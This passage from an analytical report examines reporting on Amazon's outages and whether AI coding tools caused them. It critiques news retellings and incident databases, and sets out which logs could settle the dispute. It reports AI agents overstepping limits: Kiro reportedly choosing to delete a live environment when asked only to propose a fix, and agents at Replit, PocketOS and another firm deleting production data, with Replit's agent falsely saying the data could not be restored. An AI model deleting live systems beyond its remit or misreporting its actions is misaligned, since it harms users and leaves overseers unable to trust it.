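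The first outage also produced about 1.6 million errors across Amazon's marketplaces worldwide. More shoppers noticed the second, however. It began at about 2 p.m. Eastern time and lasted roughly six hours (Rooprai, 2026). Reports on Downdetector, where users record problems with online services, peaked at about 22,000. Amazon apologised and attributed the problem to "a software code deployment".

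The outage linked to AI therefore accounts for less than 2 per cent of the orders reportedly lost on the two days. A headline that combines "6.3 million lost orders" with "AI coding tool" would be misleading. The totals are also less precise than they look, because neither summary explains how Amazon counts a lost order, or whether the count includes orders from shoppers who came back the next day and bought the same thing.

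Downdetector also logged user reports of minor problems with AWS on 5 March, although Amazon says AWS was not involved in the shopping site's failures. The reports are consistent with Amazon's account, since users may blame the wrong service and AWS had a separate problem that week because drone strikes had damaged some of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

### The briefing note

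On Tuesday 10 March, Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a weekly meeting called This Week in Stores Tech, or TWiST. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shopping site's technology, had told staff by email that the site's availability "has not been good recently". Tom's Hardware reported that the meeting was usually optional, but that Treadwell had asked people to attend this time. Amazon called it a regular operations meeting, and both descriptions are probably accurate.

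*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a briefing note for the meeting, which the Financial Times had seen. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", related to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other things. The blast radius of a change is how much else breaks when it goes wrong. The trend went back to the third quarter of 2025, well before that week's outages.

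CNBC also obtained internal documents and, according to Roytburg, reported that Treadwell acknowledged Amazon had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI. This admission is more useful than the phrase about AI-assisted changes because it identifies something Amazon thought it lacked, but it does not show that the missing safeguards caused any particular outage.

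Fortune's two accounts differ on which news outlet discovered that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting. Roytburg credits the Financial Times, which had reportedly seen both versions, while Nolan (2026) credits CNBC in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*.

Neither article gives a reason for the removal. Somebody may have checked the incidents as part of a routine review and found that AI had played a smaller part than the first draft suggested. Or a manager may have worried about how the phrase would look if it leaked. The timing would help distinguish these explanations, because an edit made after reporters had called Amazon for comment would look much more like damage control than one made the previous week.

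Even the original wording, "Gen-AI assisted changes", is ambiguous. It could mean that AI wrote faulty code, that AI tools let engineers ship more changes than reviewers could handle, or only that engineers had been using AI when the failures occurred. The note also listed other factors. According to Heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*, some developers blamed job cuts and said that critical problems had increased since the January layoffs. Amazon denies that the cuts contributed.

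### Amazon's second rebuttal

On 11 March, Amazon published a response objecting to the suggestion that "AI-written code" had caused several outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

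Amazon did not give the date of the wiki incident, but it was very probably the 2 March outage, the only one that the internal documents reportedly linked to Q. If so, the two accounts are consistent, since the tool would have helped cause the outage, as the documents indicated, by giving advice rather than by writing faulty code.

The company went further and said the cause was "unrelated to AI". The best argument for this is that the wiki was wrong, so an engineer who read it directly might have made the same mistake. But that engineer might also have noticed that the page was several years old, or that a newer page contradicted it. An AI tool that turns an old page into a confident answer can hide those clues. Amazon has not published the advice or said whether the tool showed its source, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the tool made.

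Quinn thought this explanation reflected poorly on Amazon, because one person acting on bad information had still been able to cause widespread damage. Amazon came close to conceding this when it wrote that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have".

The rebuttal also covers a shorter period than the note. Amazon described outages "that occurred over the course of a week", while the note concerned a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025. AI tools could have been involved in one incident that week and in several others the previous autumn. Amazon did not say how many of the earlier incidents involved AI, which matters more for judging the trend.

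### What the Financial Times corrected

In the same post, Amazon complained that other outlets had repeated false claims "even after the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions". Amazon did not say which assertions the newspaper had corrected, and the coverage by Roytburg, Canadian Occupational Safety and Quinn doesn't identify them either.

Amazon's post also disputes the number of incidents involving AI, the role of AI-written code, the involvement of AWS and the existence of new approval rules. The newspaper may have changed its wording on any of these. It could also have made a small correction that Amazon described in general terms to make the whole report look unreliable. Comparing the first published version of the article with the current one would show what changed.

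### The disputed approval rules

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that they would not, and in its blog post it denied introducing "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools".

Business Insider then reported on a document in which Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones whose failure can directly affect shoppers. According to NDTV, the main requirements were that engineers get two people to review a change, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforced Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell described these as temporary practices that would add "controlled friction".

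The reported rules are consistent with Amazon's denial because they depend on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether AI helped. An engineer who had never used an AI tool would still need two reviewers to change the checkout system, while someone who used AI on a minor internal website might need none. So Amazon could truthfully say that it had no new approval rule for AI users, even though many of them now needed more approvals than before.

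Some coverage blurred this distinction. Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* connected the "controlled friction" specifically to AI-assisted changes. In the sentence NDTV quotes, Treadwell applies it to changes in the most important parts of the retail business and does not mention AI.

The senior sign-off is harder to explain. Tom's Hardware and Rogelberg both trace it to the Financial Times's account of Treadwell's email. The newspaper may have misread the email, or Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped or broadened into the reset. Canadian Occupational Safety reports a narrower denial, in which Amazon said it was inaccurate to suggest that these engineers needed senior approval for "every" AI-assisted change. That would be consistent with a rule covering some of those changes, though "every" may be the magazine's word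 rather than Amazon's. The article also describes the reset in detail and includes no denial of it from Amazon.

The reset seems to address the 5 March outage more directly than the one involving Q. An engineer had reportedly put a change into production without going through the formal documentation and approval process, and the new rules made that process compulsory for the most important systems. The rules would help less against bad advice from an old wiki, unless a reviewer happened to know the right answer.

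Treadwell also promised longer-term safeguards, both "deterministic" (fixed rules that give the same result every time) and "agentic" (AI agents that check changes). Amazon's retail managers were evidently worried about how engineers were using AI, but did not want them to use it less.

### What March adds to the December question

The March reports concern another part of Amazon and probably another tool, and they say nothing directly about Kiro. In Amazon's account of the wiki incident, an engineer acted on the AI's advice, whereas in December Kiro reportedly chose the deletion and carried it out. Even if AI had caused all four of the March incidents, Amazon's account of December could still be right.

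Nolan describes a case that more closely resembles the December outage. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began destroying the live version, including a database with years of course data. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support and later admitted that he had relied too much on the agent and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. That account attributes the deletion to both the human mistake and the agent's action, which Amazon has avoided doing for the December outage.

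The March documents weaken Amazon's February statement that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools. Within about three weeks, some of its managers had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend that began months earlier. Their list doesn't flatly contradict the statement, because it doesn't compare error rates and the managers worked in retail, not at AWS. But it suggests that "no evidence" may have meant that nobody had compared error rates with and without AI tools, and that at least some people inside Amazon suspected a difference.

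An Amazon engineer who spoke anonymously to Nolan gave a reason for that suspicion, saying that some people had become so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, the lack of review is partly an effect of the tools, so Amazon can't treat it as a separate human failing.

The 5 March outage also resembles the December one in a way unrelated to AI. In both, according to the reports, someone was able to change a live system without the approval Amazon normally expects. The peer review that AWS introduced after December probably did not cover the retail systems, since AWS and the shopping site are run separately, though it may have covered them and failed. The repeated lapse supports Amazon's argument that its controls were a large part of the problem. It also makes "user error" a less satisfying explanation, because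 the same weakness appeared in two divisions within three months.

The March outages best show how to read Amazon's denials. In February, the company denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson then confirmed that the event had happened outside AWS. In March, it denied that AI-written code was at fault, while describing an outage that began with bad advice from an AI tool. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, but reportedly introduced them for everyone who worked on certain systems. Each denial may well be accurate as worded, but rejects a narrower claim than a casual reader would suppose. Amazon's statement that the December interruption was "not AI" deserves the same careful reading.

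## How retellings changed the story, and which records could check it

Later accounts of the December interruption include details that the Financial Times did not report, such as the size of the fault and the words the engineer supposedly typed. Some would, if true, answer questions the newspaper left open, but none of the retellings below cites a new witness or document for them. The added details are therefore evidence only of how the story changed.

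| Later version | February article |
|---|---|
| An engineer asked Kiro to fix a small bug | Engineers let an AI agent "resolve an issue" of unstated size |
| No confirmation prompt appeared | The agent worked "without intervention"; only Amazon mentioned prompts |
| Kiro itself needs two people's sign-off | Engineers normally need a second person's approval |
| Kiro caused both incidents | Three employees linked the earlier one to Amazon Q Developer |
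| Both incidents happened in December | One happened in mid-December, the other earlier on an unstated date |
| Kiro deleted a "coding environment" | Kiro chose to delete "the environment", and customers lost a service |
| AI-written code was to blame | Kiro made "certain changes"; the article mentions no faulty code |
| The December event led to the lost orders of March | The article came out before the March outages |

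### The small bug and the missing prompt

By 21 February, the "issue" had become "a minor software issue" in *AI Coding Agent Causes Major AWS Outage at Amazon* (Aurelius, 2026), which cited only unnamed reports. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, later called it "a small bug". Docker also printed what it presented as the engineer's whole prompt, which asked Kiro to check the Cost Explorer issue in "cn-northwest" (AWS's code for Ningxia) and "propose a fix".

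Docker names no source for the prompt. Its article appeared after the March outages and recommends Docker's own product as the remedy, so the prompt is probably an illustration that Docker didn't label as one. Readers could easily mistake the prompt for reporting because the article also contains accurate details, such as the names of the executives who signed Amazon's November memo about Kiro.

If the prompt were real, it would be very damaging to Kiro, because it would mean Kiro exceeded its instructions by carrying out a deletion when the engineer had asked only for a proposal. Docker seems to have missed this, because it also writes that Kiro didn't malfunction and was doing what it was designed to do.

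Docker writes that there was no confirmation prompt, and *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a post on a personal blog, similarly says that Kiro acted "without asking for permission first". Both probably stretch the senior employee's ambiguous phrase "without intervention". The blog post presents a timeline from "initial trigger" to "resolution", but the only time it gives is the 13-hour total.

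### The two-person rule

The two-person requirement appeared on 20 February in The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), which said that Kiro "normally requires sign-off from two humans". The Verge may have counted the engineer and the colleague who would normally approve the change, so the number could be right. But the article described a rule for Amazon's engineers as a feature of Kiro.

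Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* made the same change. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) went further and attributed the requirement to "people familiar with the incident". Its wording is so close to The Verge's that it was probably paraphrasing that article, in which case it presented a journalist's mistake as information from insiders.

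A reader who believes that Kiro has a built-in two-person check might assume that the engineer's broad role switched it off, which makes Amazon's explanation seem more complete than it is. Gizmodo's other change makes the explanation seem less complete than it is. Amazon had said that the engineer's permissions were broader "than expected", but Gizmodo wrote that they were broader than those of lower-ranking employees. Giving a senior engineer more access than a junior one isn't a misconfiguration, so Gizmodo's version leaves out the mistake that Amazon says caused the outage.

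### Two incidents become one kind

The telecoms news site Capacity reported in *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (20 February 2026) that at least two outages happened in December. Capacity probably merged the newspaper's first two sentences, which mention two outages and then describe one in mid-December. It also wrote that the "December incidents" followed the large October outage, but the earlier AI-related incident has no public date and may have happened before that outage. The article includes a statement from AWS that describes only one event.

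A day later, in an update to *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?*, Slashdot wrongly said the Financial Times had reported that Kiro caused two outages in December. Below that, it reproduced the opening paragraphs of the newspaper's report, which stop before mentioning Amazon Q Developer. It wrongly credited them to Reuters, so a reader could easily count one report as two.

Gizmodo also blamed Kiro for both incidents, but The Verge, TechTarget and Docker distinguished between the two tools. Two failures by Kiro would be some evidence of a problem with that product, while failures involving two different tools would point more to how Amazon's engineers were using AI.

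The clearest evidence of copying is a spelling mistake. Tom's Hardware called the tool "Koiro", and OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* contains the same passage with the same misspelling, so the two articles are not separate accounts of the outage.

### The environment, the code and the lost orders

In March, Futurism wrote that the tool had deleted and recreated "the entire coding environment". Harvey (2026) used nearly the same phrase on 12 March in *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*. The phrase suggests a developer's workspace, and deleting one wouldn't normally make a service unavailable to customers.

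The AI Incident Database instead understated the deletion, writing that Kiro reportedly deleted "part of the working environment". Docker and the personal blog both call the environment a production environment. That is a reasonable inference because customers lost a service, but the newspaper's sources said only "the environment".

Harvey's headline came out the day after Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused the failures on its shopping site, so the claim was already circulating. Harvey's article mentions the denial. It also lists the December outage as evidence, although Kiro could have deleted an environment without writing any code for the service. Docker later attributed both main March outages to AI-written code, but the internal documents reportedly linked only the first to an AI tool.

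Docker also made the strongest causal claim, that the December event "set the conditions" for outages in which Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. It doesn't explain how losing a cost-reporting service in China could have affected Amazon's shopping site three months later. In March, the Financial Times introduced the AWS incidents with the word "separately". Weak approval rules may have contributed to both events, but that wouldn't mean one caused the other.

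### Incident 1442

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. It created incident 1442, its entry on the December event, on 5 April 2026. The entry then listed only The Verge's report. It now lists five reports: articles by The Verge, Engadget and Gizmodo, Amazon's February post and the personal blog.

The list does not include the Financial Times article, which the three news articles and the blog retell. The five reports therefore depend on two original sources: the newspaper's anonymous insiders and Amazon, which disputes their account. Another retelling would not add a new source.

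The entry's written description uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout and includes Amazon's denial. But its machine-readable fields give the date as 15 December 2025, and only a separate note explains that this is approximate. They also list Cost Explorer, the service that stopped working, as an implicated AI system, though nobody has suggested that it helped cause the outage. A researcher who downloads the data and counts incidents by date or by system could miss both problems.

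A language model labelled the cause in the entry as "AI". The AI Incident Database defines this field as the entity "presented as the main cause of the risk", so the label describes how the reports present the event, not a finding about its cause. The alternative label, "human", covers improper use of AI systems, which is close to Amazon's explanation, but Amazon wrote only one of the five reports. "AI" is also the usual label, chosen for 699 of the 988 incidents (about 71 per cent) counted in the database's description of the field.

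According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the system uses a language model to summarise the reports on an incident and assign the categories, then to rate the severity of the harm in a separate step. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents. The paper gives no error rate for the cause label.

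A later test, reported in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), did cover causes. Two experts classified ten incidents and then agreed on a final answer for each. On the causal categories, all eight models matched those answers more often than the experts had originally matched each other. But the experts had to rely on the reports alone and ignore anything else they knew, so the test shows that a model can read a set of reports about as well as a person can. If the reports are wrong, both will probably get the cause wrong.

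The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news about AI incidents. One entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), is marked as AI-generated, and its summary says Kiro made "unauthorized changes". This is nearly the opposite of the newspaper's account, in which engineers allowed Kiro to make changes. A second entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*, combines the AWS and shopping-site outages and attributes them to poor review of AI-generated code.

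The OECD warns that these entries don't represent its official views. McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the AI Incident Database "does not offer one canonical source of truth". The database is still useful for finding the coverage and Amazon's reply in one place. But if someone cites both databases and three news articles for the deletion, all five references rely on the same four anonymous people.

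### How research papers use the case

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, applies Amazon's explanation for the December interruption to the March incidents. After describing the orders lost in March, it says, citing The Register, that Amazon attributed those incidents to misconfigured access controls. Amazon's explanation for March concerned advice that an AI tool took from an outdated wiki.

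The substitution hides Amazon's admission that an AI tool had supplied bad advice. Readers would have trouble noticing this because the passage doesn't mention Kiro or December. Michels and colleagues also present the outages as an example of the dangers of vibe coding, which they define as accepting AI-generated code without reading it. There is no public evidence that anyone did this in either of the March outages they describe.

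Ginac (2026) handles the case better in *Epistemological Debt*. The paper is about software whose behaviour none of its maintainers can explain, and it uses Amazon as an illustration. Ginac cites Amazon's two rebuttals separately, matches each explanation to the right event, and labels the paper's own reading as an interpretation. Ginac also states that the paper does not claim generated code caused any of the failures.

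The paper still has weaknesses as a source on December. It cites Amazon's rebuttal but not the article Amazon was rebutting, and never mentions the reported deletion. Ginac describes the dispute between Amazon and the press as one over whether AI wrote the code, which fits March much better than December. The paper also says that two incidents "followed" the memo recommending Kiro, which suggests a connection that the sequence alone does not establish. One of them is the 5 March outage, which the internal documents reportedly did not link to an AI tool.

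### A standard of evidence

Companies that run agents on live systems can keep much better evidence than any of these accounts contain. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence an insurer would need after a loss involving a company's own AI system. The paper doesn't discuss Kiro, but its standard suits the December dispute because it requires proof that doesn't depend on the company's word.

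Under this standard, an independent reviewer should be able to establish what happened "without relying on the insured's memory or narrative". The company's records must show what state the AI system was in, what information shaped its behaviour, which controls and permissions applied, what the system did, and how that caused the loss. The reviewer doesn't have to be able to replay the event exactly.

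The table applies this approach to an event like the one in December. Amazon has indicated that it carried out an internal review but has not otherwise said which of these records it kept.

| Record | What it could answer | What it could leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and files given to Kiro | Whether the engineer asked for a small fix, a rebuild or a deletion | Whether the engineer knew the system was live |
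| Kiro's action log | Whether Kiro proposed the deletion, and what it had read first | Why the model preferred that option |
| Kiro's version, model and settings | Whether authorisation prompts were on for that action | Whether the engineer read them |
| AWS access logs | Which role deleted which resources, and when | Whether the engineer or Kiro chose the command |
| The role's permissions and their history | Who set the permissions, and how long they had been in place | What access the company had meant to give |
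| Approval records | Whether a colleague approved the change | How carefully the colleague checked it |
| Monitoring and support records | When customers lost the service and got it back | Why the service failed |
| The postmortem | What Amazon concluded and decided to fix | Whether the other records support its conclusions |

Several details that the retellings added would be easy to check against these records. The prompt would show whether there was a small bug, and Kiro's log and settings would show whether it requested confirmation. The resource names in the AWS logs would probably show whether the deleted resources belonged to a developer's workspace or to the live service.

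Settling the central dispute requires more than one record. Suppose, as an invented example, that AWS's log shows that the engineer's role deleted a stack at 10:02. That entry is consistent with both Amazon's account and the newspaper's. A log of the engineer's session with Kiro could show who chose the deletion. If the engineer had written "delete this stack and rebuild it" at 10:01, the engineer made the choice. If the engineer had written "repair the failed update" and Kiro had proposed the deletion, Kiro made the choice, even if the engineer approved it. A reviewer would have to match the times in both logs to be sure they concerned the same action, which is why Leung and colleagues want companies to link their records as well as keep them.

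An agent's later explanation is much weaker evidence than its log. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted live data on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored. Leung and colleagues conclude that investigators should rely on logs, database records and backups instead of the agent's account. If someone asked Kiro afterwards to explain the deletion, its answer might also be plausible but made up.

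The postmortem has a similar limitation because it is the company's own account. It would give outsiders far more information than they have now, but they would need at least some of the underlying logs to check it.

### Public evidence and private records

PocketOS's account of how a coding agent deleted its production database and backups shows how much a company can disclose. According to founder Jer Crane, the agent had a problem with its credentials, searched the company's code and found an access token created for an unrelated purpose. The backups were stored with the database, so a single command using that token deleted both in nine seconds.

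Leung and colleagues score the evidence in each case from 0, for no usable reconstruction, to 3, for evidence that could support an insurance claim. They give PocketOS a 2, because the public accounts suggest that investigators could reconstruct the main steps. The public evidence about the December outage would probably earn a 0 or a 1, since nobody has published the prompt, the commands or the approvals. Amazon's private records might well earn a 3.

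A company's private records are hard to trust when the company chooses what to keep and disclose. Leung and colleagues warn that companies will be tempted to keep only favourable records if money depends on the result. They suggest outside audits, disclosure to regulators or checks by the insurer.

Amazon's account would be especially hard for outsiders to check. A company that buys an AI agent often has to ask the vendor for some of the records, so at least two parties have part of the evidence. But Amazon makes Kiro, runs the access-control system and employed the engineer, so it could assemble a nearly complete account without anyone's help. The main outside source may be the local company that operates the affected Chinese region, which could have its own support requests and status notices from that day.
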